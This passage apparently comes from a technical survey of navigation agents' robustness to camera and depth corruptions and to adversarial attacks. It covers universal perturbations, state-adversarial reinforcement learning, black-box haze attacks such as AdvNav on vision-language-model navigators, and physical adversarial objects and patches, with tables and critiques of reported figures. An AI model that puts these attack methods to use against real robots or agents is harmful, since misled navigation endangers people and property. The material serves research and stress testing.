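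The ordinary network's average is exactly the mean of the seven scores from 2021, so Zhang and colleagues appear to have compared their agent with the old one's published results. Their agent does better on this benchmark, but it still fails in 86% of episodes and so has little practical use.

### When the depth image is corrupted

Adding a depth camera made the 2021 agents much more robust. In PointNav, the agent with both cameras succeeded in at least 98.7% of episodes under five of the seven corruptions. Its success rate fell to 95.7% with a cracked lens and 89.1% with a narrow field of view. Under spatter, adding the depth camera raised the success rate from 33.6% to 98.9%. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues corrupted only the colour images. They suggested that agents with depth were more robust because they relied less on colour.

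Jiang and colleagues later tested corrupted depth images as well. They ran three VLN agents and four ObjectNav agents under eight corruptions of the colour image and four of the depth image. The depth corruptions were random noise, missing readings, false readings from light that bounces off several surfaces (multipath), and rounding to a few distance values (quantization). Severity was at or slightly above the middle of the scale.

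An agent's retention score is the share of its clean score that it keeps, averaged over the corruptions. VLFM did best under image corruption, with a retention score of 0.94. It searches for an object by building a map from depth images and using a vision-language model to choose which unexplored area to visit next. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, two VLN agents that use only colour images, scored 0.62 and 0.64.

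The colour-only agents were also more vulnerable to black-outs, in which some frames turn black. Their success fell by 22% to 27%, while success fell by 15% for ETPNav, a VLN agent with a depth camera, and did not fall for L3MVN, an ObjectNav agent with depth. This agrees with the results from 2021, but the results for corrupted depth images look very different.

| Agent | Clean success | Random depth noise | Multipath |
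|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav (VLN) | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav (ObjectNav) | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN (ObjectNav) | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM (ObjectNav) | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM was the most robust agent when the colour image was corrupted, but it never succeeded when its depth image contained random noise. It may navigate mainly by depth, which would explain why it could tolerate poor colour images but not poor depth images. The 2021 finding that depth helps therefore applies when the depth images are accurate.

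Retention scores can hide such a failure because they are averages. L3MVN succeeded in 2% of episodes with random noise, 25% with missing readings, 34% with multipath and 51% with quantization. Its retention score for depth is therefore 0.56, although it almost always fails under random noise and quantization does not lower its success rate. Someone choosing an agent for a building with many windows would need the result for missing readings, which often occur on glass.

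Jiang and colleagues argue that how an agent combines its cameras matters more than whether it has a depth camera. ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone, while WMNav reasons from colour images and uses depth only to calculate where things are. Under depth corruption, both kept 87% of their success, but WMNav kept 86% of its SPL while ETPNav kept 79%. This fits the argument. The noise results fit it less well, because ETPNav lost only three percentage points to random noise even though it depends on depth for every waypoint.

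The kind of map may also matter. If an agent calculates which parts of the floor are blocked directly from each depth reading, a few false readings can put obstacles across an open doorway. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) describes such an agent, which was highly robust to colour corruption but failed when the depth noise had a standard deviation of 0.05z², where z is the distance. With distances in metres, that is 5 centimetres at one metre and 80 centimetres at four metres.

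A simple filter restored the agent's normal performance by replacing each depth reading with the median of the nine readings in a 3 × 3 square around it. This works well against random noise because a single false reading rarely changes the median. It would help less with a large glass door, where all nine readings may be missing or wrong. A similar filter might also fix VLFM's complete failure under random noise, but Jiang and colleagues did not test one.

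Neither benchmark shows what happens when the colour and depth images are corrupted together. In the dark, a depth camera with its own light source may keep working while the colour camera fails. But dirt, rain or a hard knock could easily affect both cameras, and then neither could compensate well for the other.

Jiang and colleagues also ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. With clean images, both reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed with both noisy low-light images and black-outs, while ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps respectively. This matches the simulations, in which agents that used depth were less affected by poor colour images. But the results give only one step count or failure per condition, so they can't show how often either agent would succeed. The robot test also covered only colour and instruction corruptions, not the depth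 noise that had done the most damage in simulation.

### Agents that follow written instructions

VLN agents have to recognise the landmarks in their instructions, so one would expect them to resemble the ObjectNav agents more than the PointNav agents. In *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN*, Kang, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) tested HAMT, an agent that jumps between fixed viewpoints and sees a full panorama at each one. They used five of the corruptions from 2021 at the middle severity because they considered higher severities unrealistic.

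| Corruption | Success rate | Relative drop | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | | 11.5 m |
| Low light | 62.6% | 5.4% | 12.2 m |
| Motion blur | 59.1% | 10.6% | 12.4 m |
| Spatter | 58.7% | 11.3% | 13.3 m |
| Defocus blur | 55.2% | 16.6% | 13.9 m |
| Speckle noise | 51.7% | 21.9% | 13.6 m |

The paper gives the range of drops as 5.4% to 21.1%, but the success rates in its table give a largest drop of 21.9%. The corruptions rank in almost the same order as for the ImageNet classifier, with only spatter and motion blur swapped. Kang, Perincherry and colleagues suggest that HAMT inherits these weaknesses from its image encoder, which was trained on ImageNet.

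HAMT's performance drops much less than that of the ObjectNav agents, but this doesn't mean that VLN is the more robust task. HAMT was tested on milder corruptions, and it moves between fixed viewpoints, which takes few decisions and rules out collisions.

A faster version of HAMT, which saves computation by skipping or reusing some views, lost 12% to 32% of its success rate under image corruption. Under speckle noise, its success rate fell from 60.4% to 40.9%, but the share of routes that passed within three metres of the goal fell only from 72.0% to 61.4%. Like the ObjectNav agents, it often got near the goal but failed to recognise that it had arrived. In one example with spatter, it should have stopped at the top of a staircase but went on into the next room.

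More recent VLN agents use large vision-language models and move in small steps through continuous space. In *FlowDec*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested NaVid, which takes colour video as input, under twelve corruptions. They used two standard sets of routes: R2R-CE, with 1,839 episodes, and RxR-CE, with 3,669 episodes and longer, more detailed instructions. The table gives the relative drops in success rate.

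| Corruption | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter image | 17% | 11% |
| Defocus blur | 20% | 11% |
| Pixelation | 28% | 14% |
| Low light | 28% | 14% |
| JPEG compression | 32% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 36% | 7% |
| Impulse noise | 41% | 24% |
| Gaussian noise | 48% | 31% |
| Snow | 49% | 33% |
| Shot noise | 49% | 34% |
| Low contrast | 50% | 36% |
| Fog | 58% | 36% |

The corruptions rank similarly by severity on the two sets of routes, with a rank correlation of about 0.87, calculated from the published success rates. So the order of severity can stay fairly stable for one agent even when its routes and instructions change. The main exception is motion blur, which is the least harmful corruption on RxR-CE but only the sixth least harmful on R2R-CE. Every corruption did less relative damage on RxR-CE, perhaps because its longer instructions mention more landmarks, so the agent can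 miss one and still find its way.

Zhang and Chen attribute the order to NaVid's training data, which included changes in light and motion blur but not fog, snow or strong noise. This is plausible, but they did not retrain the agent to test it. Low contrast, a common effect of poor light, was nearly as harmful as fog. Another possible explanation is that fog and low contrast both make the edges of walls and furniture hard to see.

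The results also show how much a retention score depends on the choice of corruptions. NaVid kept 77% of its success on RxR-CE, averaged over these twelve corruptions. Jiang and colleagues measured 62% for the same agent on routes from RxR, using their own eight corruptions. Corruptions with the same name can also differ greatly. Spatter was one of the mildest in their test but the worst of the seven for the PointNav agent in 2021.

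Zhang and Chen also ran NaVid on a four-legged robot for 20 trials on each of four tasks. NaVid succeeded in 20% and 5% of trials on two indoor tasks with artificial noise, and in 10% and 35% on two outdoor tasks with changing light and motion blur. They report no trials on the same tasks with clean images, so the low success rates may be due partly to the corruption and partly to the difficulty of using a simulator-trained agent on a real robot.

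*What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested StreamVLN and JanusVLN, two agents built on different vision-language models, under four disturbances. Making the image 80% darker or correspondingly brighter reduced their success rates by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Raising or lowering the camera by 60 centimetres reduced StreamVLN's success rate by 4 to 7 points and JanusVLN's by 10 to 11.

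Motion blur and an unsteady camera reduced success far more. Strong blur lowered StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, a relative drop of 38%, while JanusVLN's relative drop was 90%. Both agents were trained to follow the same kinds of instructions, and JanusVLN scored higher on clean images, so neither the task nor clean performance explains the difference.

To simulate an unsteady camera, Wang and colleagues turned the view 40 degrees left at one step and 40 degrees right at the next. Both agents' success rates fell by about 65%. The correct route stayed the same, but the images no longer showed where a forward step would lead. The view also jumped by 80 degrees between steps, although these agents normally turn only 15 degrees at a time. Wang and colleagues deliberately made this test much more severe than the shaking of an ordinary robot.

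Motion blur is the corruption that appears in most of these studies, and its effect ranges from almost nothing to almost complete failure.

| System | Relative drop under motion blur |
|---|---|
| PointNav agent with colour camera | 3% |
| NaVid on RxR-CE | 7% |
| HAMT | 11% |
| NaVid on R2R-CE | 36% |
| StreamVLN | 38% |
| ObjectNav agent with colour camera | 66% |
| ImageNet classifier | 86% |
| JanusVLN | 90% |

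Blur strength differs between studies, so the table cannot be used to rank the systems. It does rule out a general claim that navigation is either more or less robust to motion blur than classification. The 2021 comparison between a classifier and a PointNav agent would have looked very different with JanusVLN as the navigation agent.

Wang and colleagues also developed their own agent, StereoNav, which lost only 8% of its success to motion blur and 37% to the unsteady camera. They attribute this robustness to its two cameras and its training to estimate depth. But StereoNav also receives the goal's approximate or exact position, shown as a red dot in its images. On clean images, adding this dot to a one-camera version raised success from 34.4% to 52.3%. The dot may also account for part of StereoNav's robustness, just as the position sensor probably helped the PointNav agents cope with blur.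 Testing StereoNav under blur without the dot would separate the two explanations.

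## Perturbations optimised against a whole route

Tests with blur, noise and dirt show how an agent copes with typical accidental disturbances to its images. Searching for the most harmful perturbation within a size limit estimates its worst-case performance. When the target is a classifier, the search only has to find a perturbation that changes as many labels as possible, but for an agent it also has to account for where each changed action leads.

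### Changed labels and lost reward

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding one fixed pattern to photographs can change the label a classifier gives to most of them. They computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The patterns altered pixel values by at most 10 on the 0–255 scale and changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. The pattern computed for the VGG-19 network also changed more than 53% of the labels given by each of five other networks.

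The search for such a pattern counts changed labels and gives every photograph the same weight. The corresponding objective for an agent is the lowest expected total reward over an episode,

δ* = argmin_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} J_δ(π),

where J_δ(π) is the expected total reward when the agent chooses its actions from π(a | s + δ).

The two objectives can favour very different patterns. Suppose an agent reaches a goal 8 metres away in 40 actions and receives the usual reward: the metres it gains, minus 0.01 per action, plus 10 for success. Without discounting, it earns 8 − 0.4 + 10 = 17.6. Pattern A makes the agent turn needlessly in ten places and turn back at the next step each time, which adds 20 actions and lowers the reward to 17.4. Pattern B changes only one action, making the agent stop halfway, after 20 actions, with a reward of 4 − 0.2 = 3.8. Pattern B therefore changes a tenth as many actions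 as pattern A but lowers the reward by 69 times as much.

### Perturbations that can differ at every step

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In state s, an adversary shows the agent a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as a norm ball around s. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), distinguishes this from the older "robust Markov decision process", in which the environment's dynamics change, as when a wheel slips.

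For a fixed policy, the expected total reward under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

For every permitted false observation, the equation gives the agent's action, where that action would lead and the value of the rest of the episode if the adversary continues to interfere. The minimum is the lowest of these values. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the true worst-case values. This is feasible for small problems, but not for camera-based navigation, because there are far too many states and permitted images.

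The best policy against such an adversary is harder to find. Zhang and colleagues constructed a three-state problem in which the normally optimal policy earns nothing, because the adversary always makes it choose the wrong action. A policy that acts at random still earns something, since false observations can't affect it. They also proved that a policy that is best in every state may not exist, because protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another.

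They did find a limit on the damage. If no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action probabilities by more than D (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions), then the loss from any starting state is at most

2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · R_max · D,

where R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.99, this is about 19,800 · R_max · D. The total reward can't vary by more than 200 · R_max in any case, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 1%. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so this is the same quadratic growth as in imitation learning.

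Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by considering long-run consequences. They attacked agents controlling simulated walking bodies, which observe joint positions and speeds rather than images. One attack used the false observation that changed the agent's action most. Another estimated the long-run value of each action, then steered the agent towards low-value actions. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes.

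| Task | No perturbation | Random noise | Largest change of action | Guided by long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

How much an attack gains from targeting long-run value depends on the task. In Walker2d, the attack that changed the action as much as possible did no more harm than random noise, while the attack guided by long-run value removed 80% of the reward. In Humanoid, the two attacks were almost equally harmful.

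The theory covers agents without memory and adversaries whose false observations depend only on the current state. It does not cover the illusory attacks on CartPole, because those depend on what the agent has seen and done before.

### The same pattern at every step

Ying and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely compute a new perturbation for every frame while a robot is moving. They therefore studied a universal perturbation, which needs no computation during the episode, and suggest that an attacker could apply it by sticking a patch on the sensor. But their experiments add the pattern to the image digitally. A real sticker can block or tint light but can't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of brighter and darker pixels.

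In their version of the decision process, the agent observes s + δ in every state s, with the same δ throughout. This is a special case of Zhang and colleagues' process, with the adversary limited to a single choice of δ. Under the same size limit, the worst constant perturbation therefore can't do more harm than the worst perturbation that may vary from state to state.

Attacks that vary the perturbation from frame to frame can still do worse in practice than a constant one, because they may not find the best perturbation. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on DreamerV3, an agent with memory that learns a model of its surroundings. In a simulated walking task with image input, a constant pattern cut the reward by 23%, while four earlier methods that computed a new perturbation for each frame cut it by 2% to 19%. In the video game Pong, the constant pattern cut the reward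 by 14%, and the other methods cut it by 10% to 67%. Each method was tested over five episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent's memory dilutes perturbations that change quickly. Their attack, which changes slowly, removed 26% of the reward in walking and 86% in Pong. Without the smoothing over time, it still removed 27% in walking, so slow change does not seem to be the main reason it works. Restricting the search to a small set of harmful patterns computed in advance mattered more, since the loss was only 7% with a random set of the same size. As in Walker2d, the method that changed the action probabilities most was not the most harmful, removing 17% of the reward in walking.

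### Which steps matter most

To find a harmful constant pattern, Ying and colleagues needed to know how the expected reward J_δ changes with each pixel of δ. The difficulty is that δ affects not only each action but also which states the agent reaches. They extended a standard result from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem, to this case. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let Q_δ(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with the pattern on its images. The value of being in s is the average over the actions it might take: V_δ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s + δ) Q_δ(s, a).
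2. A small change in δ has two effects on this value. It shifts the action probabilities in s, and it changes what the following states are worth. With ∇ for the rate of change with respect to δ,

   ∇V_δ(s) = Σₐ Q_δ(s, a) ∇π(a | s + δ) + γ Σₐ π(a | s + δ) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) ∇V_δ(s′).

3. The last term contains the same quantity for the next state, so the same expansion applies to it, then to the state after that, and so on. This leaves only the first term, summed over all the states the agent may reach:

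   ∇J_δ = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d_δ(s) Σₐ Q_δ(s, a) ∇π(a | s + δ).

Here d_δ(s) is the share of time the disturbed agent spends in state s, with later steps weighted less by the discount. The formula requires the gradient of the agent's action probabilities, which comes from its neural network, but not a gradient for the building, which would be very hard to compute.

In the earlier example, suppose the pattern moves 10 percentage points of probability from the correct action to another one. If the other action is a needless turn, which loses 0.02, the expected loss is 0.002. If it is a stop halfway along the route, which loses 13.8, the expected loss is 1.38. The formula therefore gives the stop almost 700 times as much weight as the turn.

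Ying and colleagues compared their two methods with a static method, which lowers the average probability of the agent's preferred action on frames from clean routes. Unlike the formula, the static method ignores how much each action matters and uses the states that the undisturbed agent visits. Their two methods each change both of these things, so the comparison can't show which change is responsible for an improvement.

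One of these methods, which can be called reward-based, estimates Q_δ from the rewards on sampled routes or from the agent's estimate of long-run value. The other, goal-based method uses only whether the agent reached the goal. It gives actions on a successful route more weight the closer they are to the end, and gives all actions on a failed route a weight of zero. Its estimates are more stable than the reward-based ones, but once every sampled route fails, they contain no information about how to make the pattern more damaging.

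The proof assumes that each action depends only on the current image. The Habitat agents in the experiments have memory, so the pattern also affects an action through the earlier images. A calculation that uses only the current image would miss this part of the effect, but the formula can be extended by making the action probabilities depend on the whole sequence of disturbed images.

### Results in Habitat

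Ying and colleagues tested PointNav agents that the developers of Habitat had released. Each agent had either a colour or a depth camera, plus the ideal position and compass sensor. For each method, they computed one pattern from five sample routes and added it to every frame of 100 episodes from Habitat's small test set, 994 from the Gibson buildings and 495 from Matterport3D (MP3D), whose buildings are larger. The table gives the success rates.

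| Camera and buildings | No perturbation | Static | Reward-based | Goal-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, Habitat-test | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Colour, Gibson | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Colour, MP3D | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Depth, Habitat-test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Depth, Gibson | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Depth, MP3D | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Most of the patterns must have misled the agents as well as hiding what the camera sees, because the attacked agents did far worse than agents with no camera. Savva and colleagues' agents succeeded without a camera in 62% of episodes in Gibson and 35% in MP3D. Spatter probably misled the PointNav agent in the same way.

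The evidence that modelling the sequence helps is much weaker. It made a large difference in only one of the six rows, depth images in Gibson, where success fell to 0.44 with the static pattern and to 0.05 with the goal-based one. With 994 episodes, this gap is too large to come from the choice of test episodes. On Habitat-test with depth images, the three methods tied. In both MP3D rows and with colour images in Gibson, the static pattern had already reduced success to 5% or less, so no other method could do much better. A smaller limit on perturbation size would have made these comparisons more informative.

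A single pattern per method is also weak evidence about the methods themselves. The success rates show precisely how harmful each pattern is, but a different set of five sample routes could have produced a more or less harmful one. Ying and colleagues don't report how much the results vary when they repeat the optimisation.

They did vary the number of sample routes for the depth agent on Habitat-test.

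| Sample routes | Static | Reward-based | Goal-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

More data did not improve the static method, but it made the reward-based pattern much more harmful. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase in harm to a better gradient estimate, which fits the theory. But almost all of the increase came between 10 and 15 routes, which could be luck, and more routes may also have meant more rounds of optimisation. The goal-based method, which was the most harmful in Gibson, hardly improved, although it also models the sequence.

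Minimising an agent's reward differs slightly from minimising its success rate. On colour images in Gibson, the goal-based pattern produced the lowest success rate, 0.01, but the average reward was −1.63, compared with −4.98 for the static pattern. An agent that stops at once fails but loses almost no reward, while one that wanders away from the goal for 500 steps loses at least 5 points. Optimising a pattern to minimise reward may therefore produce long detours rather than early stops, even though both count as failures.

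The experiments also had no comparison with random patterns of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the optimisation. Random noise alone can do great harm. Savva and colleagues added it to the depth image and reduced the SPL of a depth agent in Gibson to 0.12, though they defined the size of the noise differently. The agents were also early baselines that Savva and colleagues had trained for 75 million steps, whereas the near-perfect agents in *DD-PPO* were trained for 2.5 billion. It is unknown whether the stronger agents are more robust.

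### How large the colour perturbation was

Ying and colleagues limited the pattern's root-mean-square change per pixel value (its Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of values) to 0.5 for colour and 0.03 for depth. They don't state the scale of the colour values, and a limit of 0.5 allows a very different amount of change on each of the two usual scales.

| Colour limit | Change per value, on 0–255 | Share of a typical photograph's norm |
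|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, if values run from 0 to 255 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | about 5 | 4% |
| Ying and colleagues, if values run from 0 to 1 | 127.5 | about 100% |

The last column uses Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' figure of about 50,000 for the average norm of an ImageNet photograph and assumes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

If the scale is 0 to 255, the change averages half a brightness level. Nobody could see it, and it would partly disappear when the camera rounds its values to whole numbers, so cutting success from 83% to 5% would be striking. If the scale is 0 to 1, the pattern is about as strong as the picture itself, and the same drop would be unsurprising.

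Ying and colleagues say they followed the usual setting for universal perturbations, but neither reading of their colour limit matches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' Euclidean limit corresponds to about 5 on the first scale and 0.02 on the second. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes their other limit, a maximum change of 10 out of 255, as a popular choice. The depth limit of 0.03 would be close to the usual setting if depth values run from 0 to 1. If that range covers ten metres, the limit corresponds to an average error of about 30 centimetres, which is moderate but could easily matter at a doorway. The depth results are therefore easier to interpret than the colour results.

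### Searching without access to the network

*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey, classifies Ying and colleagues' method as a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can see inside the agent's network. In *AdvNav*, Li and Jiang tested VLN agents without that access. Their program adds a smooth, haze-like pattern to the agent's images, has the agent follow the whole instruction, and uses its behaviour to choose the next pattern. The pattern stays the same throughout a run, but the program searches for a new one for each instruction.

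They tested HAMT, the VLN agent that jumps between fixed viewpoints, on 2,349 instructions in 11 buildings. They also tested MapGPT, which uses a general vision-language model to choose each move, on 165 instructions with each of two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V. For comparison, they searched for the most harmful brightness change, black patch position and random noise level. The table gives the attack success rates.

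| Perturbation | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Random noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

AdvNav was the most harmful perturbation for all three agents. The ranking of the others depended on the agent, as it did with ordinary corruptions. The black patch harmed HAMT more than noise did, while MapGPT was much more sensitive to noise.

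Li and Jiang combined two kinds of feedback to guide the search. Route-level feedback measures how far from the goal the agent stops and how efficient its path is. Per-step feedback compares the probability of the correct action with that of the most likely wrong one. On a sample of instructions for HAMT, the attack success rate was 23.40% with no feedback, 30.85% with route-level feedback alone, 45.74% with per-step feedback alone and 47.87% with both.

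This is consistent with the idea that an attack should consider the whole route, because the aim of the search was still to make the agent fail. Per-step feedback only made it easier to find patterns that do this. HAMT's routes consist of a few jumps, and most small changes to a pattern leave the outcome the same, so route-level feedback does not show which of those changes helped. The longer routes in Habitat might give a different result.

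The advantage of combining the two is also uncertain. The percentages fit a total of 94 routes that HAMT completed without a perturbation, so 45.74% and 47.87% correspond to 43 and 45 failures. A difference of two routes could easily be chance. The gap between route-level feedback (29 failures) and per-step feedback (43 failures) is more convincing.

### Many trials for each instruction

For each instruction, the search ran up to 20 rounds of ten patterns. It needed 6.77 rounds on average for HAMT, or about 68 runs of the same instruction from the same starting point. An attack counts as successful if the search finds any pattern that makes the agent fail, so the attack success rate is not the chance that a given layer of haze or dust would do so. In Kang, Perincherry and colleagues' test of five ordinary corruptions, HAMT lost only 5% to 22% of its success.

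Choosing a separate pattern for each instruction accounts for part of the difference. When Li and Jiang fixed the pattern's shape and adjusted only its strength, the attack success rate was 27% to 34%, depending on the shape. With the full search on the same number of instructions, it was 47%. Ying and colleagues had a harder task, because a single pattern had to work in every episode.

Real attackers could rarely run this search, because they would need to send the robot along the same route dozens of times, read the probabilities of its possible actions and know the correct action at each step. The method is more realistic as a stress test that a developer runs before deployment. Selecting the worst of many trials is appropriate for such a test, as it is when measuring robust accuracy. A better search might find more failures. Three other search methods with the same kind of pattern reached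 only 19% to 39%.

Repeated trials create a further problem with MapGPT. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so an agent may fail by chance in one run and succeed in the next. An agent that completes an instruction in 95% of clean runs has a 97% probability (1 − 0.95⁶⁸) of failing at least once in 68 runs, even if the pattern has no effect.

The published percentages suggest that MapGPT's clean results varied. The attack success rate counts only instructions that the agent completes without a perturbation, and the number of these should be the same for every attack on the same 165 instructions. With GPT-4V, however, AdvNav's 87.30% fits 55 of 63 instructions, the black patch's 27.40% fits 20 of 73, and the brightness search's 55.26% fits 42 of 76. Either the agent completed different instructions each time, or the samples of instructions differed.

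Li and Jiang do not report repeated clean runs, which would show how many failures occur by chance, but their comparison with the black patch gives a rough limit. They gave each method the same budget of trials, so chance failures should have helped the patch search as much as AdvNav. If so, chance accounts for at most about 18 percentage points of the 66% with Qwen3-VL and 27 of the 87% with GPT-4V. A better control would be to run each instruction as often on clean images as on perturbed ones, and then to retest the selected pattern in new runs. This problem does not affect HAMT's 49.70% if the agent always takes its most probable action, because it then follows the same route whenever its images are the same.

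## Physical objects in the scene and changes of viewpoint

A scratch on the lens affects the same pixels wherever the robot goes, but a poster stays fixed to the wall, so its position in the image changes as the robot moves. Anyone who can enter the building can put up a poster, while adding a pattern to the camera requires access to the robot or its software. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives this difference in access as a reason to study altered objects in the scene.

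A universal perturbation adds the same δ to every frame. For an altered object, let R(x, sₜ) be the image that the camera produces of scene x from state sₜ, and let x′ be the same scene with the altered object. The perturbation is then

δₜ = R(x′, sₜ) − R(x, sₜ).

It depends on where the agent is, and so on its earlier actions. It is zero whenever the object is out of view.

Suppose the poster is a 40-centimetre square, and the camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 256 pixels wide. From one metre away, the poster is about 51 pixels wide and covers 4% of the image. From four metres, it is 13 pixels wide and covers 0.25%. Seen from 60 degrees to the side, it looks about half as wide. An attacker therefore can't rely on any particular arrangement of pixels reaching the network.

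### The dispute over distance and angle

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (July 2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes defeat most physical attacks. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool either an object detector or a traffic sign classifier, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. The table gives the share of signs recognised for two of their attacks.

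| Printed signs | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Detector test, unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Detector test, altered | 29% | 27% |
| Classifier test, unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier test, altered | 47% | 7% |

In the detector test, the alteration more than halved recognition from close up and made almost no difference from farther away. However, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs at the farther distance, so the attack had fewer detections to prevent. In the classifier test, the alteration did more harm from farther away, probably because its pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues concluded that an alteration works best at one distance, so an approaching car would read the sign correctly most of the time. They left open whether anyone could make an object that fools a network from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, such attacks might be only "a curiosity with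 little practical impact".

In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that such objects exist. They optimised an object's surface for a range of views instead of a single image. A classifier shown 100 photographs of an altered 3D-printed turtle from different viewpoints called it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. It mistook an altered baseball for an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and was right in 10. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally required a larger alteration.

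The two sets of results are compatible, because the stop sign patterns had not been optimised for different distances and angles. The turtle also had to fool only a classifier, whereas a detector must find the object too. But in December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had co-written the sceptical paper, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that physical objects could fool two detectors if the alterations were large. Changes of viewpoint therefore make subtle attacks harder but don't rule out physical attacks.

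Later studies examined whether fooling a detector is enough to make a whole vehicle fail. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on four detectors within a driving system that also tracked objects, planned and steered. It identified weaknesses in the attacks that limited their effect on the whole system, then proposed an attack designed to overcome them.

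*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly remember a sign until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign about 35% of the time. If it instead succeeds at either all ten or none, with a 90% chance of succeeding at all ten, it hides the sign 90% of the time. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there, since one false detection might be enough.

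Researchers are still testing how far attacks carry over to new viewpoints. *VIPA* (2026), which projects patterns onto a scene, tested the patterns at distances and angles not used to optimise them, but only from the front.

### Altered objects along a route

In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested agents that move through a simulated house to answer a question, such as what colour the car is. They altered several objects in the views that most influenced the agent's answer. They compared this attack with two earlier methods designed for static scenes, MeshAdv and one by Zeng and colleagues. The table shows how often the main agent answered correctly when it started 10, 30 or 50 steps from its target.

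| Method of altering objects | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.23% | 44.19% | 39.94% |
| MeshAdv | 16.07% | 15.34% | 13.11% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 17.15% | 16.38% | 14.32% |
| Liu, Huang and colleagues | 6.17% | 4.26% | 3.42% |

The static methods alone caused roughly three quarters of the drop in accuracy. Taking the route into account may not explain all of the rest, because altering more objects, up to about five, also made the attack stronger. An agent without memory lost about as much accuracy as the main agent, so the attack doesn't depend on memory.

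The route mattered much more when the aim was to make the agent stop early. From 50 steps away, the main agent normally covered about a third of the distance to its target. The static methods hardly changed this, but with the objects that Liu, Huang and colleagues altered, the agent covered only 2% of the distance. From 10 steps away, no method much changed where the agent ended up.

The altered objects also worked when agents started from new places: these agents answered only 7% to 8% of questions correctly. The objects were less effective when the simulator's original renderer drew the scene instead of the one used to compute the alterations. This suggests real cameras and lighting would weaken them too.

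Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, attached a patch to the object that an ObjectNav agent was looking for. The agent used a separate detector to recognise its goal, and they designed the patch to make that detector miss the object from many angles.

| Goal | SR without patch | SR with patch | SPL without patch | SPL with patch |
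|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 100% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Plant | 93.75% | 62.50% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Chair | 100% | 83.33% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Sofa | 100% | 78.57% | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 56.25% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
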